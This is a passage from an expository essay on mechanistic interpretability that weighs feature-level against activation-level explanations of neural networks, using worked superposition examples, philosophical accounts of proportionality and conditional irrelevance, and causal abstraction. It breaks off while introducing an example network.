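# Explaining neural networks by features or by activations, and whether the explanations survive perturbation

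## Activations, features and three kinds of robustness

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights, the constants that each layer uses in its arithmetic, but nobody decides what the numbers in between should stand for. Anyone with access to the network can read all of these numbers, and they explain any output exactly. That explanation is almost useless to a person, though, because a large model produces millions of numbers for a short paragraph. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, therefore mostly explains networks by the properties that the numbers seem to encode. These properties are called features, and examples are that the text is in French or that the picture contains a wheel.

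Researchers disagree about whether features are the right level for an explanation, and about what would make them right. It is also unclear how well a feature-level explanation holds up when someone changes the numbers, the input, a part of the network or the training run. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out the assumptions many researchers start from: networks encode the state of internal variables as features, successive layers combine the features in circuits, and the circuits together implement algorithms that people can to some extent describe. Features, circuits and algorithms are each a possible level of explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to treat the choice among them as a hypothesis to test. A clear result at one level does not show that the network is organised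 at that level.

### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for a given input. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate vector for each token position. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each vector is a point in a space with that many dimensions, called the activation space.

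A transformer layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

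This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer adds until a later layer subtracts it. The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons communicating through it. A single MLP typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have about 100 neurons for every dimension.

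The coordinate axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Rotating the whole stream, and rotating every weight matrix that touches it to match, changes the entries but not the model's outputs. Inside an MLP, however, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so the axes matter (they form a "privileged basis") and it makes sense to ask what a single number, or neuron, represents.

Ideally, each neuron would stand for a single thing. By the standard Barez and colleagues use, a neuron stands for blue if it is strongly active on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and if changing its activation by hand pushes the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons do not meet this standard. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that is active for images of both cats and cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

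A neuron can come to respond to several features in more than one way. The features may be at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neuron axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two features in two dimensions. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but it loses no information, and rotating back restores the original. Noise during training can also spread one feature over several neurons, or the network may store more features than it has neurons.

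People seem to find directions that combine many neurons easier to understand than single neurons. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) tested this on ResNet50, an image classifier, with 560 participants and 15,720 responses. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a direction, then picked which of two further images belonged with them. They did better with directions, most clearly in the deepest layers. Setting a direction to zero also lowered the classifier's score for an image more than setting a neuron to zero did, which is evidence that the network relied on the directions. The study covered only one classifier and one method of finding directions.

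### What "feature" refers to

The word "feature" has been stretched over several different objects. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count four uses within mechanistic interpretability, and other parts of machine learning add a fifth:

- a single neuron, as in early work that found curve detectors in image classifiers;
- a direction in activation space;
- a latent, meaning one entry in the list of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns (more on this device shortly), which is the sense that *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts;
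- a node in a circuit, where a circuit is a part of the network's computation drawn as a graph, with arrows for the flow of information;
- a property of the input, as in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), where any function of an image that correlates with a class counts, even a noise-like pattern that no person would recognise.

From here on, "feature" means a property that researchers take the network to represent and use. They usually model it as a direction in activation space with a strength. An autoencoder's entry is called a "latent" instead, because it may or may not match a feature the network uses. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also distinguish the two terms, and they concede that "feature" has no satisfying formal definition yet.

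With a direction $w_i$ and a strength $f_i$ for each feature, the model of an activation is a weighted sum:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i .$$

This is the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known illustration is that the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Only the representation has to be linear, however the network computes it. A network could use a very complicated function of the words to compute whether a text is sarcastic and still represent sarcasm as one direction. Barez and colleagues judge that there is substantial evidence against the strong version, which says that all concepts are represented this way. The weaker claim that some are has good support, since researchers can often detect a concept, or steer a model's behaviour, with a single direction.

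### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space with $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A layer uses superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that are not quite perpendicular. This causes interference, which means that when one feature is on, a measurement along a neighbouring direction picks up some of it.

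In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce this. Their small networks compressed a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then rebuilt the list as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network whose features were always on stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely on, the network stored more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

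Rarity matters because interference causes errors only when features are active at the same time. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and each is independently on with probability $p$. A read-out with a threshold fails only when both are on, and it recovers a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 99% at $p = 0.01$. The best read-out without a threshold recovers half the variance, however rare the features are. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it, as the 45-degree rotation shows.

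In a toy model the directions are there to inspect. In a real network someone has to estimate them, and the usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied one to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. With slightly simplified symbols, their encoder computes a strength for each latent $i$, and their decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

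$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + \beta_i), \qquad \hat{h} = d_0 + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i .$$

Training adjusts the encoder directions $e_i$, the decoder directions $d_i$ and the offsets $\beta_i$ and $d_0$ to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\, \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\, \|d_i\|_2 \Big].$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss, which penalizes inaccurate reconstructions. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every active latent and is weighted by $\lambda$. It includes the length $\|d_i\|_2$ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking all its strengths and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate. The penalty also makes strengths too low, even when a feature is plainly present. Later designs avoid this, for instance by keeping the $k$ largest strengths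 and zeroing the others.

Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder had about 34 million latents. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both images and text. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

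### Three features in two dimensions

A case from Shi and colleagues is small enough to check by hand, and it is also an arrangement that trained toy models reach by themselves. Put three features, A, B and C, in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_A = (1,\, 0), \qquad w_B = (-0.5,\; 0.87), \qquad w_C = (-0.5,\; -0.87).$$

A feature's value is the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, or zero if that product is negative. This amounts to a sparse autoencoder with three latents, no offsets, and these vectors as both encoder and decoder directions.

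When A is fully on, the activation is $(1, 0)$. The raw readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C. The negative readings are interference, and the cut-off removes them, so three features fit into two dimensions without error as long as only one is on at a time. If A and B are both fully on, each reads only 0.5. If all three are fully on, their directions cancel, the activation is $(0, 0)$, and no read-out could distinguish this from all three being off.

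Suppose the activation moves sideways, from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.2)$. The raw readings become 1, −0.33 and −0.67. After the cut-off they are 1, 0 and 0, as before. B stays off until the sideways shift reaches about 0.58, where its raw reading crosses zero. A negative offset of 0.1 on each latent would raise this threshold to about 0.69, but would also make every true reading 0.1 too low. Trained networks also have regions, called activation plateaus, in which moving an activation barely changes anything downstream, but these may not arise in this way.

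The decoder rebuilds $(1, 0)$ from readings of 1, 0 and 0, so the whole shift of $(0, 0.2)$ ends up in the reconstruction error. A later layer that takes the activation itself as input still receives this shift.

### Output, reading and explanation

Three different things might survive a push like this. An output is robust if it stays nearly the same. For classifiers, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) formally defines this as the class staying the same under every input change below a chosen size. A feature reading is stable if the measured feature strengths stay nearly the same. An explanation is robust if it still correctly predicts what the network does, whether or not the output changes. This last claim is close to the most demanding of the six kinds that Shi and colleagues distinguish, which is that an explanation predicts outcomes it was not fitted to.

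Suppose a researcher explains a network's output as the reading of A minus the reading of B. The table shows this explanation applied to three networks. Each starts with the activation $(1, 0)$ and an output of 1, and $y$ is the second coordinate of the activation.

| What the network computes | Activation moves to | New readings of A, B, C | New output | Account predicts | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
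| A − B | (1, 0.2) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | all three |
| A − B | (1, 1) | 1, 0.37, 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | robust explanation only |
| A | (1, 1) | 1, 0.37, 0 | 1 | 0.63 | robust output only |
| A − B − 5y | (1, 0.2) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | stable feature reading only |

The three networks behave identically whenever A is the only feature on, so telling them apart requires a perturbation. A perturbation that leaves the output unchanged is weak evidence for the account, because "the output equals A" and even "the output is always 1" also correctly predict the result of the small push to $(1, 0.2)$. The larger push is a better test because the account must predict how much the output changes.

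When the network computes only A, the output stays steady because B has no effect on it, which is also why the account fails. A steady output can therefore be evidence against an explanation. In the network with the $5y$ term, the feature readings stay steady while the output collapses, because the output depends on the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The same could happen with real autoencoders, since those used on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unreconstructed.

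### What researchers perturb

Researchers perturb an activation by pausing the computation at some layer, changing the vector and running the remaining layers. They may add a random vector of a chosen length, take a step along a feature's direction (steering), or substitute an activation from a different input (patching). The effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its length. In the plane above, a step of 0.2 perpendicular to A's direction leaves all three readings unchanged, while a step of 0.2 along A's direction raises A's reading by 0.2. A step of 0.2 towards B lowers A's reading by 0.1, and B's reading stays at zero.

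Ablation removes a component or a feature, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. When features overlap, ablating one can also change the reading of another. If only B is on, deleting the part of the activation that lies along A's direction lowers B's reading from 1 to 0.75. Researchers can also edit the weights, which changes how the network treats every input.

Changes to the input range from rewording a prompt to adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations found by searching for ones that mislead the network. In research on adversarial changes, a "robust feature" is a property of the input that still correlates with its class after such a change, not a stable reading inside the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to robust explanation by looking for circuits that provably remain valid under every input change up to a set size. In one example,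 a photograph of a bird with almost invisible changes, the circuit with the guarantee contained an extra filter that responded strongly where the changes were concentrated. That filter may steady the circuit there, and an explanation based only on the clean photograph could easily have left it out.

The remaining kind of perturbation changes the training run or the method of decomposition. A researcher can refit the autoencoder from a new random start, with more latents, or with a different sparsity penalty. This leaves the network and its output unchanged, so only the readings and the explanation based on them can change. Retraining the network is more drastic. Two separately trained networks share no coordinate system, so the researcher must first decide which features correspond, and any conclusion about stability depends partly on how they were matched.

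## The argument for explaining at a higher level than activations

Researchers can record every activation behind an output, so they need a reason to give an explanation that leaves most of that record out. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Its activations at a middle layer, together with the weights of the later layers, determined the answer. Most researchers would still rather say that the model answered "Paris" because it represented the text as being about the Eiffel Tower and about a location. The usual argument for this has three premises:

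1. An explanation of an outcome should cite what would have changed the outcome, and omit what would not.
2. The exact activations could have been different without changing the output.
3. The features could not.

Therefore, an explanation of the output should cite the features and not the exact activations.

Premise 1 is a claim about explanation in general, and philosophers have debated it for decades. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about particular networks, so they could hold for one network or input and not another.

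### Foxes, rabbits and a pigeon

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) discusses a standard example that goes back to the philosopher Alan Garfinkel in 1981. Foxes multiply in one season, and in the next there are few rabbits. An ecologist would explain the shortage of rabbits by the number of foxes. Someone with perfect records could instead list where every fox and rabbit was at each moment. The list would be true, but a small change in events would have made it false. If one rabbit had turned left instead of right, for example, it would have escaped the fox that ate it. But with so many foxes about, another one would probably have eaten the rabbit anyway, and the population would still have fallen.

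Stephen Yablo made the idea more precise with a condition called proportionality. In his example, a pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. "It pecked because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "it pecked because the target was scarlet", although both are true. Under Yablo's definition, as given in *Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018), a property is proportional to an effect if nothing less specific would have been enough and nothing more specific was needed. Being red is proportional to the pecking, because the pigeon would have ignored targets of other colours but pecked at any shade of red. Being scarlet is not proportional, because it is more specific than the pecking required.

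In the argument about networks, the exact activation corresponds to scarlet and the features correspond to red. Many different activations could represent a text as being about the Eiffel Tower. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and their usual example is pain, which might involve different nervous tissue in an octopus and in a person. Multiple realizability alone is not enough for the argument, because two activations can share all their features and still lead to different outputs. Similarly, a pigeon trained to peck only at scarlet would treat scarlet and crimson differently, even though both are red.

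### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward calls the missing condition conditional irrelevance. Write $h$ for the activation, $f(h)$ for the list of feature values, and $N(h)$ for the output that the remaining layers compute from $h$. Once the feature values are fixed, everything else about the activation is irrelevant to the output if

$$f(h) = f(h') \;\Rightarrow\; N(h) = N(h') \quad \text{for all } h, h' \text{ in } H,$$

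where $H$ is the set of activations under consideration. The features must also matter, so at least one pair of activations in $H$ with different feature values has to give different outputs. The details of an activation are not irrelevant outright, because changing them freely can change the features and thereby the output. They only become irrelevant when the features are held fixed.

The condition is equivalent to $N(h) = g(f(h))$ for some function $g$. If all activations with the same feature values give the same output, $g$ can be a table that pairs each list of feature values with its output. With this table, we can work out from the feature values alone how the output would have changed under any change within $H$. In a real network the equality would hold only approximately, and it might hold for the activations that ordinary text produces but fail for more unusual ones.

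Conditional irrelevance guarantees that some account in terms of these features is correct, but it doesn't establish which one. In the example of three features in a plane, the network that computes A − B meets the condition. The network that computes A alone also meets it, even though "the output is A minus B" is false of that network. The network that computes A − B − 5y fails the condition because its output collapsed while its readings stayed the same.

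The condition also cannot single out a level of explanation, because it holds trivially at both extremes. It holds if $f(h)$ is $h$ itself, and it holds if the only "feature" is the output, as in the explanation that the model answered "Paris" because it was in a state that leads to the answer "Paris".

### The full trace of a computation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the lowest-level rival to a feature-level account the straightforward explanation. For an input $x$ with output $y$, it is the complete trace of every multiplication and addition on the way from $x$ to $y$. It is in effect a formal proof that the network outputs $y$ when given $x$, and it always exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept it as a valid mechanistic explanation because it concerns the network itself, refers to real parts of it, gives an unbroken causal chain and could be shown false,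 but they don't think it is a good one.

Their standard is a list of explanatory virtues drawn from the philosophy of science, which they take to be signs that an explanation is true. The trace does well on accuracy, precision, consistency and falsifiability. These are the virtues they find it lacks:

| Virtue | What it requires | Why the trace lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | A short description | It does not compress the weights at all |
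| Co-explanation and unification | Accounting for several observations together, beyond accounting for each separately | It treats every input independently |
| Fruitfulness | Correct predictions about new cases | It makes no novel predictions |
| Being hard to vary | Small edits make the explanation worse | Small changes to single weights typically leave the network's performance as it was |
| Lawfulness | Appeal to general principles | It contains only the arithmetic of one case |

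The trace also does not use background knowledge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues of a good explanation.

The verdict that low-level explanations are unfruitful is less convincing than some of the others. A trace for one input predicts nothing about the next, but anyone with the weights can compute the next trace and so predict the output perfectly. The criticism therefore applies to a single recorded trace, not to all explanation at the level of activations.

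Being hard to vary is also less clear than it looks. Changing any number in the trace makes it false as a record, so in one sense nothing could be harder to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a formula for the virtue, however. They score each explanation $E$ by

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. The explanation counts as hard to vary when no small edit would raise its score. If the data are the network's outputs, the trace probably fails this test. Rounding its numbers to fewer digits would shorten it and usually leave the outputs as they were. This is premise 2 again, since the extra digits could have been different without changing anything.

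The complaint about simplicity seems the most solid, and simplicity can be measured. In a method called compact proofs, researchers turn an explanation into a proof that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy on a set of inputs. The straightforward explanation corresponds to running the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a great deal of computation. An explanation that captures real structure in the network should allow a proof that takes less computation and gives a guarantee nearly as good. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models. The method also doesn't settle how much accuracy is worth giving up for a shorter proof, so it can show that one explanation is better than another on both measures, but it can't always rank two explanations.

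### Whether proportionality can choose a level

Woodward defends an account of causation called interventionism. It holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, and that a good explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. Franklin-Hall argues that interventionism only appears to support premise 1, because it puts almost no limit on what can count as a variable.

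Woodward's earlier version of proportionality required, roughly, a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect. "Red rather than not red" matches "peck rather than not peck". But so does "scarlet rather than cyan", since the pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan. Franklin-Hall's recipe produces such a match for any event by describing the actual cause in as much detail as you like and contrasting it with an equally detailed alternative that would have prevented the effect.

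The recipe is easy to apply to a network. Suppose we run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and patch in the activations $h'$ from "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes to "Rome", then "the activations were $h$ rather than $h'$" is a perfectly proportional explanation of the answer "Paris", and it mentions no features.

One objection is that scarlet and cyan are only two of many colours. Franklin-Hall considers requiring the cause variable to cover all the possibilities, which she calls exhaustivity. This requirement favours red over scarlet, but it also favours long lists of alternative causes, which no scientist gives as explanations. The pigeon might also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum, so the most exhaustive explanation is that it saw red, or got food, or felt a tickle, or received the stimulation. Similarly, the rabbits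 would be scarce because of foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed their warrens.

Franklin-Hall also tries preferring stable relationships, which depend on few background conditions. Pecking at red requires light and a working pathway from the eye to the visual cortex. The long disjunction is less stable because it requires the right conditions for every one of its parts, so this preference favors the explanation in terms of red. But interventionism also allows a variable with all these background conditions built in. The resulting explanation is proportional, exhaustive and as stable as a law of physics, but it is nearly empty, like the explanation in Molière that opium causes sleep because of its sleep-inducing power.

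In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) replies that the overshooting comes from misreading proportionality. For an interventionist, an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. Someone who learns only that the pigeon saw red or got food or felt a tickle doesn't know which of these to change, whereas someone who learns that the target was red does. "Scarlet rather than cyan" is too specific, because it gives no information about any other colour. On Blanchard's view, the best explanation is specific enough to identify the factor to change and abstract enough to cover the effects of any change to it.

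Blanchard's reply works well against empty explanations such as "The activations were in one of the regions that lead to 'Paris'", which is no help to anyone who wants a different answer. The reply works less well against very detailed explanations. One such explanation uses a colour variable with a separate value for every shade, plus a rule stating which shades make the pigeon peck. Woodward now accepts that this explanation captures the pattern of dependence just as well as the one in terms of red, and is only less economical. He changed his view after Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober pointed out that two values of a cause can produce the same value of an effect. Proportionality then permits coarse variables but does not require them. Blanchard is still inclined to prefer the explanation in terms of red, but does not argue the point.

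This case matters most for neural networks. The activations are a variable with a separate value for every shade, and the weights of the later layers are the rule. With both, we can work out what the network would have done given any other activations.

Woodward also replies to people who favour the lowest level that an explanation has to be exhibited, not just exist in principle. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the theory that governs the electrons involved. Nobody has derived the movements of the stock market from fundamental physics either. This reply works for metals and markets but not for neural networks, because a network's low-level account is stored on disk and anyone with enough computing power can run it. Woodward also allows that an exhibited derivation counts even if no human can follow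 it.

So the argument for features supports a weaker conclusion than the one it states. If conditional irrelevance holds, researchers may cite features without losing anything. Showing that they should cite features requires a further reason, such as the length of an explanation by activations or the limits of a human reader.

Franklin-Hall suggests that interventionists need some limit on which variables are allowed. They could admit only properties that are natural in some metaphysical sense. Or, as John Campbell proposes, they could prefer variables that people can actually manipulate, which might explain why we cite someone's beliefs rather than their neurons. Campbell's preference does not obviously favour features, because a researcher can set a single activation more easily than a feature, whose direction has to be found first. A user who can only edit the prompt cannot set either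 one directly.

### How the question fixes the grain

Woodward applies proportionality only once someone has specified what to explain, and he grants that this choice partly reflects the investigator's interests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a similar view in their companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). A person who wants to steer a model crudely can accept a rougher explanation than someone who wants a guarantee about its performance. They agree with Dmitry Vaintrob that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and they add that the measure of precision is also a choice.

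For example, in the network that computes A − B − 5y, every activation with readings of 1, 0 and 0 has a first coordinate of 1 and a second coordinate between about −0.58 and 0.58. The output can therefore be anything from about −1.9 to 3.9. The readings are enough to explain why the output was above −2, but an explanation of its exact value has to include $y$.

The right level for explaining a single network can depend on the question. Explaining why the model said "Paris" may well need less detail than explaining why it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.83. Once the question is fixed, though, there is a fact about which details are irrelevant to it, so the choice of level isn't a matter of taste.

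### When the premises about networks fail

Premise 2, that the exact activations could have been different, is trivially true of almost any network, because activations can vary continuously and the output is often one token from a finite list. The argument depends on a stronger claim, that the features stay fixed when the activations vary in the ways they plausibly would. That claim can be false near a decision boundary, the border between activations that lead to one answer and those that lead to another.

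Suppose the same network, A − B − 5y, answers "yes" when its output is above zero and "no" otherwise. At (1, 0.19) the output is 0.05, and at (1, 0.21) it is −0.05. The answer changes, but the feature readings are 1, 0 and 0 at both points, so the features cannot account for the difference, and the explanation must include the second decimal place of y.

When a network chooses between two tokens according to the sign of $w \cdot h + b$, the distance from the activation to the boundary is $|w \cdot h + b| / \|w\|$. No change shorter than this can flip the choice, but a slightly longer one aimed straight at the boundary will. A random change in $n$ dimensions typically moves the activation towards or away from the boundary by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length, which is 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. An experiment with random changes could therefore appear to support premise 2 even though a deliberate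 change of the same length refutes it. Researchers have to measure how far real activations are from the boundary.

Premise 3, that the features could not have been different, fails most clearly when a network has more than one route to the same output. Take the prompt "The capital of France, home of the Eiffel Tower, is". Either clue might be enough for "Paris", in which case deleting the feature for one of them would not change the answer. Premise 1, read literally, then implies that neither feature explains the answer. Blanchard acknowledges that the simple interventionist account does not cover causes with a backup. The natural repair is to switch off one route and test the other, so premise 3 should only require a feature to make a difference under some setting of the other features.

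Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both hemispheres of its motor cortex carry activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Together, these results showed that either hemisphere could maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which silencing one hemisphere alone could not have shown. Similarly, when researchers delete an attention head from a language model, later components sometimes partly compensate for it.

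Features can also be too specific. If a feature at strength 0.9 leads to the same answer as at strength 1, its exact strength is as irrelevant to the answer as the last digit of an activation. Premise 3 would then have to be about the feature being on, or above some threshold. The same reasoning that favors features over activations therefore favors something coarser than exact feature strengths, and it may extend to whole circuits or algorithms.

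Finally, a network can contain information that it does not use. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. Partly for this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and an intervention could make the pattern misrepresent the property. Requiring use makes premise 3 true almost by definition, at least where there is no backup. The empirical question is then whether a particular direction or latent is a feature at all. Some sparse autoencoder latents have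 little effect on what the model does.

### The level as a hypothesis

The best-known scheme of levels comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three ways to analyse an information-processing system. The computational level describes what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level describes how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level describes how those steps are physically carried out. For the network that computes A − B, the computational description is that it compares two quantities, and the algorithmic description is that it reads off A and B and subtracts. The implementation consists of dot products and cut-offs running on hardware.

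Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the full trace at the implementation level, where people already know essentially everything about a network. Feature-level accounts belong at the algorithmic level. Different algorithms can compute the same function, so matching the network's outputs doesn't establish which one it uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also require an account's intermediate states to match the network's, layer by layer. Even at the algorithmic level, the right explanation may not be obvious. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two teams whose explanations of the same small model, trained on multiplication in mathematical groups, both looked valid but contradicted each other.

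Marr's scheme separates the questions one can ask, but it does not show whether a given behaviour depends on single neurons, on features or on patterns across a population of neurons. Hu and colleagues propose that researchers treat the choice among these as a hypothesis and test it with evidence from adjacent levels. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds selectively to something should check whether the relevant computation survives in the rest of the population. One who finds a pattern across the population should check whether a few neurons or a local circuit would account for the behaviour alone.

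Both checks have changed people's minds. Researchers could still decode which task an animal was doing from its prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for the task. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity has sometimes been a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on that unit. But manipulating some interpretable units in image networks does change the network's behaviour, so single neurons are sometimes a reasonable choice for explanation.

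The proposal is one of six principles, and the others mostly guard against reading too much into a result at any level:

- Findings depend on how researchers measure. The results of patching, for example, vary with how they corrupt the input and how they score the effect.
- Information that is present may not be used.
- A component that matters may not do what it seems to do. Suddenly silencing a song area in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but after permanent damage to the area the bird recovers, so the silencing must also have disturbed other areas.
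- Knowing what each part does still leaves open how the parts depend on one another.
- Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions, and go back to their choice of level in the light of it.

The last of these gives a reason for higher-level explanation that doesn't rely on proportionality. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. An explanation in terms of the algorithm would therefore have remained accurate after one in terms of the components had gone out of date.

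Hu and colleagues report no new experiment and give no rule for deciding when one level of explanation is better than another. Conditional irrelevance provides part of such a rule. If two activations have the same feature readings but produce different outputs, that counts against the feature level for that question and that range of activations, and the explanation needs more detail or better features. If many different combinations of features lead to the same output, and a simpler description covers all of them, the features are more detailed than the question requires.

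## When a simpler causal model is true of a network

Conditional irrelevance does not determine which steps lead from a network's features to its output. Feature-level accounts usually include a claim about those steps, namely that the network first computes certain intermediate results and then combines them. This claim can be false even when the account predicts every output correctly. Causal abstraction is a formal test for such claims. Roughly, a simple model is true of a network if changing one of the model's variables always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

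*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this test to define what it takes for a brain or neural network to implement a computation. One of its examples is a network of thirteen variables, which is small enough to run by hand.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. If there are no loops, we can run the model by starting with the variables that depend on no others and working forwards. A neural network is a causal model with one variable for each number, and a logic circuit is also a causal model.

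The circuit in the example has four inputs, $x_1$ to $x_4$, each 0 or 1. A variable $S_1$ is 1 if the first two inputs match and 0 if they don't, and $S_2$ does the same for the last two. The result $R$ is 1 if $S_1$ and $S_2$ are equal, which happens when both pairs match or both mismatch. Psychologists use versions of this task, with shapes and faces, to test abstract reasoning. People and chimpanzees can solve it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

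An intervention overrides a mechanism. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, holds a variable at a fixed value, such as $S_2 = 1$ regardless of $x_3$ and $x_4$. Geiger and colleagues also allow more general operations that replace one mechanism with another. Like hard interventions, these must give the same result in either order when they change different variables, and a second change to the same variable must replace the first.

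An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that takes its value from another run of the model. In neural networks, this is called activation patching. We run the model on a "source" input and record a variable's value, then run the model on a "base" input with that variable fixed at the recorded value.

Take the base (1, 0, 0, 1), where both pairs mismatch, and the source (0, 0, 1, 1), where both match. The circuit gives $R = 1$ for each. If we run the circuit on the base but set $S_2$ to its value from the source, then $S_1$ is 0, $S_2$ is 1 and $R$ is 0. If a network also gives 0 after the corresponding change, we have evidence about its intermediate steps that its ordinary outputs couldn't provide.

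### Matching one model to another

Call the network $\mathcal{L}$, for low level, and the simple model $\mathcal{H}$, for high level. To compare them we need a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the simple model, and a map $\omega$ from interventions on one to interventions on the other. The simple model is an exact transformation of the network if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}) \quad \text{for every intervention } i \text{ in the domain of } \omega,$$

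where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after intervention $i$. We can change the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the change and run the simple model. Both routes have to end in the same place. The maps can be partial, so some network states and some interventions may have no counterpart in the simple model.

An exact transformation establishes that the two models agree, but *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify where the network represents each high-level variable. A constructive abstraction specifies this by giving each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and a function from the group's values to the variable's value. It ignores low-level variables that belong to no group.

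Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that every match of this kind combines three operations: leaving variables out, merging variables into groups, and merging values that the simple model does not distinguish. They connect the last of these to Yablo's pigeon, since going from scarlet to red merges values.

### A network that compares two pairs

The network has the same four inputs as the circuit. Its first hidden layer computes

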